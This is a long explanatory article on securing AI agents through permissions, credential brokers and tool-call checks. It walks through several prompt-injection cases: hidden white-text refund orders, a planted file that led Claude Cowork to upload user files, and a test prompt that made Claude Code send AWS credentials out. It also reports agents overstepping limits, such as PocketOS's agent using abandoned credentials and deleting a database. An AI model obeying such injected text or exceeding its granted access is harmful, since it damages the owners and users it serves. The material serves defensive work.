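The shop's agent is an easy case because its job fits in one small table. A general-purpose assistant may have to book a train on Monday and reorganize a budget on Tuesday, and no list of permissions written in advance will suit both.

The company may be able to make the agent's job more predictable. If most requests fall into five types, it can create five roles and have the harness select one from a menu the user sees when a task begins. The model shouldn't select the role after reading outside text, for the same reason it shouldn't choose whose token to use. The company can also run the agent on test data for a month, record the operations it uses, and grant only those. This method misses rare jobs, such as the annual accounts, and someone has to read the record before approving the permissions, since the agent may have used operations it didn't need.

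When the work is open-ended, as with coding, the company can give the agent broad access to a disposable environment. Thakker's policy for a coding agent confines it to one copy of one repository, in an environment where it can break anything and which the company deletes afterwards. The agent can propose changes to the real project but can't merge them, and it needs permission for anything that alters shared data or infrastructure.

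The remaining requests need extra access during the task. The harness can ask a person each time, but NIST warns of consent fatigue, where people who see too many requests start clicking "allow" without reading them. Attackers already exploit this habit by sending login prompts until a tired user accepts one. Some developers therefore want rules that add access automatically as a task progresses.

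### Hiding dangerous tools until the agent needs them

Iyer and Babu (2026), in *Capability Minimization as a Safety Primitive*, propose such a rule. The harness shows the model only the tools it could use for the next step of its task, and hides a dangerous tool until the task has produced evidence of authorization. The model can't call a tool that the harness doesn't offer, even if an attacker emails it instructions to do so.

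The harness keeps a set of facts about the task so far. Each tool's description lists the facts it requires and produces, its risk level and any authorization facts it needs. Read-only tools are low-risk and need no authorization. Tools that make reversible changes, such as moving a file, are medium-risk. Tools that send, delete, share or pay are high-risk.

In one of their examples, a user asks the agent to reply to Dana's email about the budget and send the reply. The agent has to search for the email, read it, draft an answer and send it. The `send_email` tool requires a fact named `recipient_confirmed`, so it stays hidden until the agent reads the email and the system records that fact from the email's verified details. If the user had asked only for a summary, the tool would never have appeared.

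When there are several routes to a goal, the harness picks the one with the lowest score:

score = number of steps + λ × total risk

Low-risk tools add 0 to the total risk, medium-risk tools add 1 and high-risk tools add 4. The operator chooses λ. At λ = 2, one high-risk step scores 1 + 2 × 4 = 9, so the harness ranks any route of up to eight low-risk steps above it.

Iyer and Babu tested the rule on 182 invented tasks with a library of about 100 tools for email, files and calendars. In 80 of the tasks, they made a dangerous tool look useful before the agent was authorized to use it. They wrote three hostile instructions for each of those tasks, for a total of 240 attacks. To remove the model's judgement from the test, they used a simple program that obeyed every hostile instruction if the tool it needed was visible.

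| Tools the harness showed | Average medium- and high-risk tools visible | Attacks that succeeded |
|---|---|---|
| All of them | 26 | 100% |
| The ten best keyword matches | 2.66 | 100% |
| Those that could run at that point | 1.51 | 75% |
| The next step on the shortest route | 0.20 | 25% |
| The next step under the risk-aware rule, λ = 2 | 0.18 | 0% |

All five methods completed every task. Iyer and Babu then compared the last two again, using seven real models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Amazon. For every model, the rate of dangerous calls was 25% with the shortest route and 0% with the risk-aware rule.

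The 0% was nearly guaranteed, since the harness had hidden the tools the attacks needed. The identical 25% equals the share of the 80 tasks that had a dangerous shortcut (20 of them), and where the platform allowed it, the researchers forced each model to pick a tool at every step. With so few tools visible, a cautious model may have had no way to refuse. The experiment is therefore a poor measure of how easily these models are misled. It is more useful as evidence that the rule could remove dangerous tools without blocking legitimate work, at least on tasks like these.

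That result depends on where the authorization facts come from. When Iyer and Babu let a hostile email add its own authorization to the set of facts, attacks again succeeded 25% of the time. Some of the benchmark's own facts also seem too easy to establish. For instance, reading a file establishes `deletion_approved`, but most owners would want a person to approve a deletion.

The rule doesn't fully solve the problem of unforeseen tasks either. Each test task came with its goal written as a fact, such as `email_sent`, and a library of hand-labelled tools. In real use, something has to translate a request like "sort out the budget" into a goal before the harness can plan a route. If a model does this after reading untrusted text, an attacker may be able to influence the goal. Iyer and Babu wrote the tasks, labels and attacks themselves, and acknowledge that the rule still needs testing on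 someone else's benchmark.

The rule has further limits when used with a database. It gives each tool one risk level, so it can't distinguish a `run_query` call that reads one row from one that deletes a table. Hiding a tool also doesn't narrow the credential behind it, so an attacker who steals the credential can do everything the hidden tools could. The rule can reduce what an agent may attempt at a given moment, but database grants still need to set the maximum access. The rule also requires no authorization for tools that only read, so an agent can still leak what it reads for a task through its replies, or through a web address if the task involves fetching pages.

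### When the permissions are too tight

The same experiment shows how a badly set control can stop legitimate work. At λ = 0.5, the harness blocked half of the tasks that needed a dangerous tool. Surprisingly, this happened because the penalty for risk was too low. The low penalty led the harness to choose the short route through the dangerous tool, but the harness then hid the tool because the agent had no authorization yet, so the agent got stuck. Attacks still failed every time, so a team that measured only security would have missed the problem.

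Database permissions can fail in the same way. Suppose customers start asking the shop when their parcels arrived, but the agent can't read the column that holds the delivery date. The database returns an error, the agent apologises, and by lunchtime 40 tickets are waiting. The developer knows the administrator password would fix the problem at once, and puts it in the harness for the afternoon. Once the tickets clear, nobody has a reason to switch back to the restricted login.

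The agent may also try to get around the restriction on its own. NIST warns that even a tightly limited agent may find abandoned credentials and use them to gain more access. This is roughly what happened at PocketOS after the agent's staging login failed.

The right repair for the shop is one line:

```sql
GRANT SELECT (delivered_at) ON orders TO support_agent;
```

Adding a missing permission takes less time than finding the administrator password if someone sees the error, knows which permission is missing and has the authority to add it. The harness should send each refusal to a named person, along with the statement that failed. That person should check where the request came from before granting anything, because a refusal may also mean the database has just stopped an attack.

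Some jobs, such as correcting a thousand wrongly priced orders, need broad access for an hour. Creating a separate role for that job is better than widening the agent's everyday role, because the developer can delete the separate role afterwards. PostgreSQL can set an expiry date on a role's password but not on a grant, so a permission meant to be temporary stays on the agent's everyday role until someone revokes it.

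## Keeping credentials where the model cannot read them

The shop's new database role still has a password, and a thief who copies it can read the orders of all 200,000 customers. How hard the password is to copy depends mostly on where it is kept while the agent works. It can be in the model's input, in the environment where the agent's code runs, or in a broker that makes requests for the agent.

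| Where the secret sits | Can a compromised model copy it? | Can it misuse the access? |
|---|---|---|
| The model's input | Yes, by repeating it in any output | Yes |
| The code's environment | Yes, if the agent can run code or read files | Yes |
| A separate broker | Only through a fault in the broker or access to its machine | Yes, within the operations the broker permits |

### Secrets in the model's input

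A developer who pastes an API key into a chat may create many copies of it. *API Secrets Should Never Become Tokens in the LLM's Vocabulary* (Kenney, Ahmadi and colleagues, 2026) lists conversation history, logs, memory stores, generated code and error messages among the places where a pasted secret can end up. Deleting the message doesn't delete those copies, so the developer has to revoke the key.

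A model can also give a secret away without any instruction to break a rule. Ahmed, Fioresi and colleagues (2026), in *CredLeakBench*, gave seven models invented passwords and personal records, then exposed them to phishing pages in a sandbox. When the user supplied a link and asked the agent to log in, every model submitted secrets to unauthorized pages in at least some of the phishing runs. All seven also leaked data when the user had only asked them to sort an inbox. (The test counted an unencrypted page at the correct address as unauthorized, so not every leak went to an impostor.)

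Most of the models leaked less in the login test when they had a list of trusted domains and instructions to verify the address. A broker can check the address against that list in ordinary code, so the result doesn't depend on how convincing the page looks.

### Secrets in the environment

Many agent frameworks guide developers to keep API keys in unencrypted environment variables, according to *The Attack and Defense Landscape of Agentic AI* (2026). This keeps the keys out of the model's input, and an agent with a few fixed tools may have no way to read them, but an agent that can run commands needs only one to print them all.

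*From Attack Surface to Defense Architecture* (2026) points out that every program the agent starts inherits the harness's environment variables unless the harness removes them, so a package installer may receive the shop's cloud login. *Towards Secure Agent Skills* (2026) notes that these variables hold many services' secrets in one place, and that reading them leaves no file-access record for investigators.

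The first design of Managed Agents, Anthropic's hosted agent service, ran code that Claude generated in the same container as the credentials. According to Anthropic's *Scaling Managed Agents*, a prompt injection "only had to convince Claude to read its own environment", and an attacker with the tokens could then start new sessions without restrictions. Anthropic considered limiting what the tokens allowed, but that would have meant assuming what Claude couldn't do with a limited token, and Claude keeps getting more capable. Anthropic instead made the tokens unreachable from the container.

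Credential files on a laptop are just as exposed. Anthropic's *How we contain Claude across products* describes an internal exercise from February 2026 in which a researcher tricked an employee into giving Claude Code a malicious prompt. The prompt looked like a routine task, but one step was to read the employee's AWS credentials file and send its contents to an outside address. Claude did so in 24 of 25 attempts. Because the instructions came from the user, the model's defences had little to detect. Anthropic concluded that only limits on file and network access would have stopped the theft.

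### One request through a broker

Suppose a customer asks the shop's agent where a parcel is, and the courier's tracking service accepts only a permanent API key. The shop puts the key in a broker. The request then goes as follows:

1. The model names a connector and an operation, here `courier` and `get_tracking`, and supplies the parcel number. Its output contains no key and no web address.
2. The harness passes the call to the broker and proves which agent it is running. In Jin, Guo and Cheung (2026), in *CapSeal*, the broker asks the operating system which process is calling, so that a caller can't simply claim to be another agent.
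3. The broker checks whether this agent may use this operation. If not, it refuses the call and logs it.
4. The broker takes the courier's address from its own configuration. It checks the details of the request, such as its path, its size and the format of the parcel number. CapSeal also rejects any authorization header that the caller supplies.
5. The broker attaches the key and sends the request over an encrypted connection.
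6. It searches the reply for the key and removes it if it's there, since a badly written service may repeat the request's headers in an error message.
7. The harness receives the cleaned reply and adds it to the model's input.

Checking permissions when a tool is called gives more protection than hiding tools from the agent. Help Net Security's *AI Agent Gateway* (2026) describes a broker from Tuskira that does both. If an attacker persuades an agent to call a tool that the broker never showed it, the broker still blocks the call.

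Removing secrets from replies is less dependable, because the broker has to detect them. It can search for the key it has just sent, but if an operation creates and returns a new key, the broker may miss it. It is safer not to offer the agent such operations.

Many programs fail if they don't find a key in their environment. Docker therefore gives the agent's sandbox a placeholder, such as `proxy-managed`, and a proxy outside the sandbox writes the header with the real key. For Git, Anthropic's service connects each repository's access token to the local copy when it sets up the sandbox, so the agent can push and pull without handling the token. Anyone copying this design should check where the token ends up, because Git normally saves a remote repository's address, including any token in it, in a readable file.

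The small service that would close the gap in the shop's row-level rule is also a broker. With it, someone who broke into the harness could misuse the tokens of customers who were logged in, but couldn't try all 200,000 customer numbers.

### What Kenney and colleagues tested

Kenney and colleagues at Corvic AI evaluated their company's own broker, Corvic Security Vault. Their threat model has five stages: a secret enters the system, the system copies it, an injection or an ordinary error leads to its disclosure or misuse, a broadly privileged token turns this into damage, and a long-lived token keeps working elsewhere. They argue that a vault can eliminate the first two stages. It doesn't limit what a broad token can do, because an agent that holds no secret can still request a destructive operation it has permission to perform.

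On 27 September 2026, the researchers ran two experiments in sandboxes where Corvic's agents execute Python code. One sandbox had a connector for GitHub and the other had one for FRED, an economic data service. They ran 16 security probes and wrote down the expected outcome of each beforehand.

Some probes searched for credentials inside the sandbox. None of its 20 environment variables appeared to contain one, and none of 12 common credential files existed. The cloud metadata services, which can also supply credentials, did not respond. The code then sent GitHub a request without a credential, but the request still succeeded as an authenticated user because the vault had added the credential where the code could not read it.

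The researchers also tested whether the vault would send a credential to the wrong place. They called three echo services, websites that return the requests they receive, and found no credential in the replies. When they called OpenAI's API while the GitHub connector was active, OpenAI rejected the request because it had no credential.

All 16 probes had the expected outcome, and nothing leaked. However, the FRED connector did not work because it sent the key in a header, and FRED requires it in the web address.

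These experiments don't give a leak rate with or without the vault. The paper names no language model, the probes did not try to mislead one, and the researchers ran no comparison in which the agent held the key itself. They also did not test several ways a credential might escape:

- A service could redirect the request to another address.
- An attacker could control the destination that the vault trusts, or change where its domain name leads.
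- Someone could capture a token while the vault was renewing it.
- The credential could leak through a browser tool or an MCP session.

Kenney and colleagues did not verify how the vault encrypts stored secrets, separates one customer from another or keeps its logs. The results are good evidence that keeping credentials separate from the model worked for the GitHub connector in the cases tested. They acknowledge that 16 chosen probes can't show how often this separation would fail, and suggest running an established prompt injection benchmark against the vault.

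The researchers also scored eight threats by multiplying likelihood and impact, each on a scale of 1 to 5. With the vault, the score for a secret pasted into a prompt falls from 25 to 4, but the score for an over-privileged connector falls only from 20 to 15. These scores are judgements, not measurements. The smaller drop for the connector makes sense, because moving a key into a vault doesn't change what the key permits.

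### Leak rates with and without a broker

Jin and colleagues compared a prototype of CapSeal with two arrangements that gave the secret directly to the agent. In tests of whether an API key used for web requests could be extracted, the key leaked in every trial under both of those arrangements and in none with CapSeal.

Scripts drove these trials, so the 100% figure does not estimate how often a real model would reveal a key. The 0% is more informative because it depends on the broker keeping the key out of everything the agent could see. No SSH keys leaked in the tests under any arrangement, so the broker could not reduce leaks there.

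The researchers also tried to use the credentials for requests outside the permitted scope. Every attempt failed, with or without CapSeal, so the experiment doesn't show that the broker prevented any misuse. The broker added a median of about 0.15 milliseconds to a web request when everything ran locally, and it would add more if it ran on another machine.

### Short-lived credentials

A broker can also issue the agent a temporary credential instead of making each request itself. If a credential is valid for a period *T* and leaks at a random moment within it, the thief can use it for *T*/2 on average, unless someone revokes it early. That average is 45 days for a 90-day key and 7.5 minutes for a 15-minute token.

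In the October attack on LiteLLM, the attacker was testing stolen AWS credentials about four and a half hours after they left the victims' systems. A 15-minute credential would have expired by then. LiteLLM's own master key had been public for 136 days when the attacker used it, so even a 90-day limit would have disabled it in time.

The average is too optimistic if the attacker still controls the agent. Expiry helps only after someone removes the attacker, who until then can copy each new token as it arrives. An attacker who can read the agent's environment for three days therefore has access for three days plus up to 15 minutes.

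It offers even less protection against misuse through the live agent, because such misuse may take only seconds. PocketOS lost its database in nine seconds, far less than 7.5 minutes.

Hartman (2026), in *Credential Broker for Agents (CB4A)*, compares three ways to run a broker:

| Design | What the agent holds | Main drawback |
|---|---|---|
| Proxy | No backend credential | Every request passes through the broker |
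| Minting | A temporary token with narrow scope | A thief can use the token until it expires |
| Wrapping | The real key, which the broker revokes later | The key stays valid if revocation fails |

Hartman recommends minting temporary tokens where the backend supports it, as AWS, Google Cloud and GitHub do. The agent then calls the backend directly, so the broker is less likely to become a bottleneck. A proxy isolates the credential better and works with services that can't issue them, but it has to parse each service's requests. Hartman's document is an individual proposal from March 2026, not an adopted standard, and was due to expire on 30 September.

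A proxy is the better choice for the shop's support agent. The agent makes only a few kinds of simple request, and a slight delay won't bother a customer waiting for an answer. Minting suits an agent that moves large amounts of data.

### Tokens bound to a key or a machine

Most tokens are bearer tokens, which work for anyone who has a copy. A bound token works only with a private key that the rightful client holds. The IETF's *OAuth 2.0 Demonstrating Proof of Possession (DPoP)* defines a standard way to do this. The client creates a key pair and gives the public key to the service that issues tokens, which records it in the token. The client then signs each request with the private key, and the backend checks the signature against the key recorded in the token.

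Someone who finds the token in a log can't use it without the private key, which was never in the log. But malware can take both if the harness keeps them in the same memory or folder.

Many computers have a chip that can sign requests without releasing the private key. *Agent Authenticator* (Ganesan, 2026) proposes giving each agent a separate hardware key for each service. A stolen token would then be useless on another machine, though malware on the same machine might still be able to get requests signed. Ganesan would restrict signing to processes launched by the authenticator, but concedes that most desktop operating systems can't reliably prove which process sent a request. He has not yet built the full system.

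A bound token does not stop the agent itself from making a harmful request, because the agent's requests have a valid signature whether its instructions came from a staff member or a malicious ticket.

### How brokers fail

The worst mistake is to attach a credential to every request the agent makes, regardless of destination. If the shop's broker let the model supply the web address, an instruction hidden in a ticket could lead the agent to request a page on the attacker's site, and the broker would send the courier's key there. The broker should tie each credential to a fixed destination and not follow redirects to other sites with the credential attached.

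Even limiting traffic to a fixed destination may not prevent data theft. Claude Cowork, Anthropic's desktop agent, runs code in a virtual machine whose proxy allowed traffic to Anthropic's own API. A malicious file in the user's folder contained instructions and the attacker's API key. Claude followed the instructions and uploaded the user's files to the attacker's Anthropic account. The proxy allowed the upload because it checked only the destination. Anthropic fixed this by accepting only requests that carry the virtual machine's own session token.

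A vault on the agent's own machine may also protect less than expected. Vinay Thakker told Help Net Security that such a vault only moves the secret. That's true if the agent's account can read the vault's files or memory. Running the vault under a separate operating-system account is a real barrier to an agent without administrator rights, but CapSeal's design explicitly does not cover attackers who control the whole machine. *Caging the Agents* (2026) describes a healthcare system that keeps the keys in a separate container beside each agent, which protects them from code inside the agent's container, but perhaps not from an attacker who breaks out of it.

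Permit.io's proxy for agents stores credentials in plain text unless the operator turns on its encrypted vault, according to *Credentials & Connections*.

A short-lived access token offers little protection if it is stored with a refresh token, a longer-lived secret that a program exchanges for new access tokens. If a thief takes a 15-minute access token along with a refresh token valid for 90 days, the average exposure goes back to 45 days. The broker should keep the refresh token and give the agent only the access token. DPoP can also bind some refresh tokens to a key.

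A broker that uses one shared key for all agents has the drawbacks of a shared service account, and a fault in its checks could give any agent the permissions of all the others. A related problem can arise with the keys that agents use to log in to Tuskira's gateway. Unless an administrator ties a key to one profile, its holder can request any profile, so a thief with one agent's key could use another agent's tools.

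Some services accept only static keys, and a broker can't change that. Ganesan cites an Astrix Security analysis of 5,205 open-source MCP servers, in which 53% relied on static API keys or personal access tokens and only 8.5% used OAuth. Thakker says a proxy is the only way to keep such a key away from the agent. The key's owner still has to replace it regularly, because anyone who steals it from the broker can use it until it is replaced.

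A broker can, however, add limits that the service doesn't offer. Railway has no token limited to managing domains, but a broker holding PocketOS's token could have let the agent only add and remove domains. The agent could not then have requested `volumeDelete` unless it found another copy of the token in a file.

A broker is also a new single point of failure. Hartman rates a compromised broker as the only critical threat on his list, because a broker must have access to the credentials it attaches or issues. To reduce the risk, he separates the program that approves requests from the one that handles credentials, so that an attacker who takes over the approving program doesn't get the credentials.

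Moving keys into a broker reduces the expected loss only if the broker is harder to break into than the places where the keys were before. Suppose three systems each have their own key, and each key has a yearly chance *q* of leaking. The expected loss is 3*q* systems per year. If one broker holds all three keys and has the same chance *q* of compromise, the expected loss is still 3*q*, but an attacker gets all three keys at once. It is reasonable to expect a broker to be harder to break into if it runs on its own machine and never executes code written by a model, but a broker that people install on a shared server and forget to update may be no safer.

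If the broker stops working, every agent that depends on it stops too. Hartman recommends that the broker refuse any request it can't check or log, with an emergency override that needs two people and expires after 30 minutes by default. He warns that without an override, pressure to keep working can lead people to create unofficial workarounds. At the shop, a developer might copy the courier's key into the harness's configuration during an outage, and the key could remain there long after the broker was running again.

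## Checking the model's actions before they take effect

Even with narrow permissions and no secrets, the shop's support agent can request refunds, because that is part of its job. An attacker who hijacks the agent can misuse this permission. The database can't distinguish a refund the shop owes from one triggered by a hidden instruction, so the shop needs checks that take the task into account.

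### The lethal trifecta

*The lethal trifecta for AI agents* (Willison, 2025) describes the three things an attacker needs to steal data through an agent: private data, hostile text and a way to send data out. Removing any one of them blocks the theft, because the agent then has nothing to leak, never receives the attacker's instruction, or can't send out what it has read. Willison (2026) considers the way out the easiest to remove, because the other two are usually what makes an agent useful. The way out can be something other than an internet connection, such as the support ticket message in the Supabase demonstration.

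The shop's agent has all three, but its row-level rules limit the private data to the records of the customer who gets the reply.

Destructive actions need a different set of conditions, so removing one part of the trifecta may not prevent them:

| Harm | Private data | Hostile text | A way out | Permission to change things |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stolen data | Needed | Needed | Needed | Only if the way out is a write |
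| Deletion or payment on an attacker's instruction | Not needed | Needed | Not needed | Needed |
| Deletion or payment by mistake | Not needed | Not needed | Not needed | Needed |

An agent with no private data and no internet access can therefore still empty a table. PocketOS's agent belongs in the bottom row.

### A refund with a hidden instruction

Suppose a customer's ticket, number 812, reports that a £30 kettle arrived broken. The kettle was part of order 4417, which also included a £250 television. The same customer has an older order, 4409. An employee, Maya, asks the agent to request a refund for the broken item in ticket 812, order 4417. The bottom of the ticket contains an instruction in white text to request a refund on order 4409 as well. The agent's database role permits this because both orders belong to the customer whose ticket is open.

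Some of the designs below treat Maya's request as the only text that no attacker has touched. A chatbot that takes instructions straight from customers has no such text, so the shop would have to supply a fixed request itself, such as "handle one refund claim on the order the customer selected", and treat everything the customer types as data.

### Rules on every tool call

Shi, He and colleagues (2025), in *Progent*, put a checkpoint between an agent and its tools. It compares each tool call with a list of rules about the tool's name and arguments, and blocks any call that no rule allows. A language model writes the rules for each task, but ordinary code applies them. Maya's request would go like this:

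1. Before the agent reads the ticket, a model turns Maya's request into three rules. The agent may read ticket 812, look up order 4417 and request a refund on order 4417.
2. The agent reads the ticket, including the white text, then looks up the order and finds that the kettle cost £30.
3. The model that writes the rules proposes a new version that caps the refund at £30. Progent applies it automatically because it only removes permissions.
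4. The agent follows the white text and requests a refund on order 4409. No rule allows this, so Progent blocks the call and returns an error that reminds the agent of Maya's task.
5. The agent requests £30 on order 4417, and the call goes through.

Updating the rules is the delicate part, since by step 3 the model that drafts them has also read the ticket. It might propose a rule that allows refunds on order 4409. Progent guards against this with a solver, a program that works out whether a set of logical conditions can all be true at once. If *A*(*P*) is the set of calls that policy *P* allows, a new policy *P*′ takes effect automatically only if

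*A*(*P*′) ⊆ *A*(*P*)

The solver looks for a call that the new policy would allow but the old one wouldn't. A refund on order 4409 is such a call, so the update needs approval. The operator can send these updates to a person, refuse them all or accept them all. In Shi and colleagues' tests, only 6% of updates needed approval.

*Extending the Formalism and Theoretical Foundations of Cryptography to AI* (2026) raises two objections to Progent. Its guarantees depend on its rules being correct and complete, and people make mistakes writing them. Hostile text in a tool's output may also lead to looser rules. The solver detects any loosening, but that helps only if somebody rejects the change.

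Correct rules still allow some misuse. The customer could leave out the white text and falsely write that the television arrived broken. If Maya's request mentions only "the broken item", a £250 refund on order 4417 matches it. To deal with this ordinary fraud, the shop needs a photograph or the returned television. Each call is also checked separately, so a rule that allows a £30 refund would allow it twice unless an update removed the rule after the first refund. The separate program that pays refunds should reject duplicates.

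Progent doesn't examine the text an agent writes. A rule can control who receives a reply, but the agent might still promise the customer £250 in it.

### Forbidden paths between tools

Under mandatory access control, a central policy decides which information may flow where, and individual programs can't override it. *Taming Various Privilege Escalation in LLM-Based Agent Systems* (Ji, Wu and colleagues, 2026) applies this to agents in a framework called SEAgent. Someone first labels every tool with what it acts on, whether it reads, writes or executes, how sensitive the operation is, whether its output is trustworthy, and whether that output is personal. Agents and document collections get labels too. While an agent works, SEAgent builds a graph of how information has passed between tools and agents, and checks the graph against the policy before each tool call.

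One of SEAgent's standard rules forbids any path from a tool with unfiltered external output to a tool that makes changes of moderate or high sensitivity. In the shop, `read_ticket` returns text written by strangers, and `request_refund` is sensitive. If the agent reads ticket 812 and then tries to request a refund on order 4409, the graph contains the forbidden path and SEAgent blocks the call.

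The rule also blocks the £30 refund for the kettle, because both refunds follow the same path and the rule doesn't depend on what Maya asked for. The shop could change the rule from "deny" to "ask", so that every refund needs Maya's approval. Or Maya could read the ticket herself and give the agent only the order number and the amount, so that no ticket text enters the task.

Developers need to choose the labels carefully. If they label `read_ticket` as local, as they might because the tickets sit in the shop's own database, the rule would never match. SEAgent also allows any call that no rule forbids, so a gap in the policy lets actions through unnoticed. It is designed on the assumption that agents exceed their task only when hostile input prompts them to, so it doesn't account for mistakes like the one at PocketOS.

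The graph is most useful when several agents work together. Ji and colleagues demonstrated an attack in which a search agent from an unverified source messaged a trusted agent that controlled a smart lock, and the trusted agent opened the front door. The search agent had no access to the lock, so checking its permissions alone would not have revealed the attack. SEAgent traced the path from the search agent through the lock agent to the `UnlockDoor` tool and blocked the call.

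### One model plans, another reads

Google DeepMind's CaMeL (2025) keeps the ticket away from the model that decides what to do. It develops an idea that Willison published in 2023, as Nikolaou, Eckhoff and colleagues (2026), in *CaMeLoT*, explain. A planning model sees Maya's request and the list of tools, and writes a short program. A reading model handles untrusted text but has no tools. For Maya's request, the program might be:

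```python
ticket = read_ticket(812)
item = ask_reader(
    "Which item does the customer say is broken?", ticket)
price = get_price(order=4417, item=item)
request_refund(order=4417, amount=price)
```

An interpreter, an ordinary program that carries out the plan line by line, then does the following:

1. It fetches the ticket and stores it in `ticket`. The planning model never sees the contents.
2. It passes the ticket to the reading model, which may well obey the white text. But all the reading model can do is return a value for `item`.
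3. It labels `item` with its source, the ticket, and with a list of who may read it. Anything computed from `item`, including `price`, inherits the labels.
4. Before the refund request, it runs the shop's policies, which are short Python functions that receive the call, its arguments and their labels, and either allow or deny it.

The white text can't cause a refund on order 4409, because the plan contains no such step and nothing in the ticket can add one. But it can still change a value the plan uses, so if it makes the reading model return "television", the plan requests £250.

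Ji and colleagues exploited this weakness in a simulated smart home. The owner asked the agent to give his daughter access to the front door, using the ID in a recent message. The planning model wrote a correct plan, but text in the message supplied the attacker's ID, so the attacker got access. A policy could have refused any ID that came from a message, but the owner had asked the agent to use one. In such cases, the policy can only identify the doubtful value and ask a person to confirm it. The shop's policy might allow refunds up to £50 and send larger ones to Maya to confirm, with the item and its price.

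Policies that run at each call also can't easily express a requirement about the whole task, such as that every incident ticket must eventually be closed. They may refuse the last step of a long plan after the agent has done everything else. CaMeLoT addresses these limitations by checking the plan before anything runs. It maps every route the plan's program could take and searches for one that breaks a rule. If it finds a violation, it describes the route to the planning model, which can try again. Nikolaou and colleagues acknowledge that CaMeLoT may reject some safe plans because its map simplifies loops.

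CaMeL also needs tools whose effects are clear from their names and arguments, as Christodorescu and colleagues point out. This is true of `request_refund` but not of a mouse click at a certain point on the screen, so the design is hard to apply to agents that operate a browser.

### Untrusted text that becomes an instruction

CaMeL protects one agent at a time, and its protection can fail when agents work together. In *Can CaMeLs Talk?*, Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues (2026) built a system of three agents, each with its own CaMeL. A user asked the coordinating agent to send Julie a summary of job applicants on Slack. The applicant database contained a hidden instruction to email the data to an outside address.

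The database agent and the coordinator both treated the records as untrusted data, and their plans didn't change. Then the coordinator inserted the summary into a sentence and sent that sentence to a third agent, which handled messages. That agent treated the whole sentence as its user's request, so its planning model read the hidden instruction and added a step that emailed the applicants' details to the attacker.

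The shop would create the same weakness if its support agent sent "please refund this customer, who says: …" to a separate payments agent. Peters-Gill and colleagues propose two channels between agents. The receiving agent's planning model can read the first, which carries instructions, but not the second, which carries untrusted values with their labels still attached.

### Attack rates and finished tasks

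Researchers tested all three designs on AgentDojo or an extension of it. AgentDojo is a collection of simulated tasks in banking, travel, office work and team chat, with hostile instructions planted in the data that agents read. The CaMeL figures come from Peters-Gill and colleagues' extended version, in which several agents share each task.

| | Progent | SEAgent | CaMeL on each agent |
|---|---|---|---|
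| Attacks that succeeded without it | 39.9% | 39.1% | 12.9% |
| Attacks that succeeded with it | 1.0% | 0% | 0.2% |
| Tasks still completed | About as many | About as many, on a different benchmark | Comparable, in earlier single-agent tests |
| Who writes the rules | A model, for each task; people can add fixed rules | People, with a model drafting the labels | A model writes the plan; people write policies on data |
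| Main extra cost | Model calls to write and update rules | Labelling every tool | A second model and a rebuilt agent |

The columns can't be used to rank the designs, because the researchers used different models and settings. Shi and colleagues made their test harder by accepting every proposed loosening of the rules, as a careless user might. Without any updates to the initial rules, the attack success rate was 2.5%. On a second benchmark, ASB, Progent cut the rate from 70.3% to 3.9%. Most of the attacks that still succeeded used tools whose names and descriptions closely resembled those of legitimate ones.

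SEAgent's 0% is harder to interpret. A system that blocks every sensitive action after the agent reads outside text will stop nearly all attacks, but it will also stop much legitimate work. Ji and colleagues measured performance on legitimate tasks with another benchmark, API-Bank, where few tasks involve untrusted text. SEAgent scored higher than an unprotected agent on tasks with one tool (75% against 70%) and lower on tasks with two (71% against 79%). Checking the policy took only a few thousandths of a second.

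Its only two false alarms on API-Bank came when an agent consulted Wikipedia and then tried to record health data or book an appointment. The researchers suggest labelling Wikipedia as trusted. That would prevent these alarms, but it would also give attackers a route to the agent, because anyone can edit Wikipedia.

*Open Challenges in Multi-Agent Security* (2025) reports that CaMeL eliminated nearly all attacks on the original AgentDojo with comparable task performance. Peters-Gill and colleagues tested CaMeL with five models and no policies on data, so their 0.2% attack success rate reflects only the separation of planning from reading. Their two-channel version reduced the rate to 0% but completed fewer tasks, with only a modest loss for the strongest models. Their test isn't fully independent, since Ilia Shumailov worked on both their paper and the CaMeL paper.

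For the shop, rules like Progent's are probably the best starting point. They fit between the existing harness and its tools, and the refund task is predictable enough for a person to write them once. In Shi and colleagues' tests on ASB, hand-written rules reduced the attack rate to 0%.

### Asking a person

Each of these designs eventually sends some decisions to a person, and depends heavily on that person reading the question. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that users of Claude Code, the company's coding agent, approve 97% of permission prompts. Most of those commands were probably safe, so the approval rate alone doesn't prove that users are careless. Anthropic therefore ran an experiment with 1,053 paid testers. Partway through a coding session, the researchers replaced the text of one permission prompt with a clearly dangerous command. Only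 143 testers (13.6%) refused it.

The testers worked in an environment set up for the study, where nothing they owned was at risk, so people guarding their own production database might refuse more dangerous commands. Anthropic also had a reason to publish a figure that made human review look bad, because it was about to replace much of that review with automatic review. Even so, it is worrying that testers refused about 17% of dangerous commands early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts.

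With human approval, Progent reduced the attack success rate on AgentDojo to 0%, but Shi and colleagues assumed a reviewer with strong security awareness, who would never let an agent send money to just anyone. The shop can't assume that Maya will be that alert at the end of a long afternoon.

Maya can get fewer and better questions. Claude Code's users rejected 39% of its plans, compared with 3% of individual permission requests. Some of those rejections must have been about taste rather than danger, but they suggest that people do read plans. Maya could approve one short plan for each refund, or be asked only about refunds above £50. The harness should write the question from the actual tool call ("Refund £250 on order 4417, television, to the original card?"), because a hijacked model could describe the refund misleadingly.

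Requiring approval for a model's actions doesn't help if users turn it off. Anthropic found that 62% of users had either used a mode that skips permission checks or clicked "don't ask again" for shell commands.

### Asking a second model

Using a second model to review actions avoids the problem of human reviewers getting bored. In Claude Code's auto mode, a classifier reviews each tool call and tries to block actions that are irreversible, destructive or aimed outside the user's environment. It blocked 89% of the dangerous commands in the experiment with human testers. It also stopped a mistake inside Anthropic that could have given an agent root-level access. Someone had asked Claude to set up read-only access to billing, and Claude chose a cloud role with full administrative control of the account.

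In one test commissioned by Anthropic, Trajectory Labs made 720 attempts at prompt injection against three Claude models in auto mode, and none succeeded. This is little evidence of what the reviewer added, because attacks on the newest Claude models succeeded only 0.09% of the time on average even without it. At that rate, 720 attempts would produce less than one success. The test is more informative about OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. Attacks on it succeeded 19.0% of the time with full access and 5.8% with OpenAI's own automatic reviewer, so the reviewer stopped roughly two-thirds of the attacks that would otherwise have succeeded.

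Apollo Research, which tests AI systems for safety, designed attacks to get past Claude Code's reviewer. Anthropic strengthened the reviewer in response, but it still missed 7% of the attacks. These attacks were more malicious than ordinary traffic, so the miss rate in everyday use should be lower, but a determined attacker would also look for the reviewer's weak spots.

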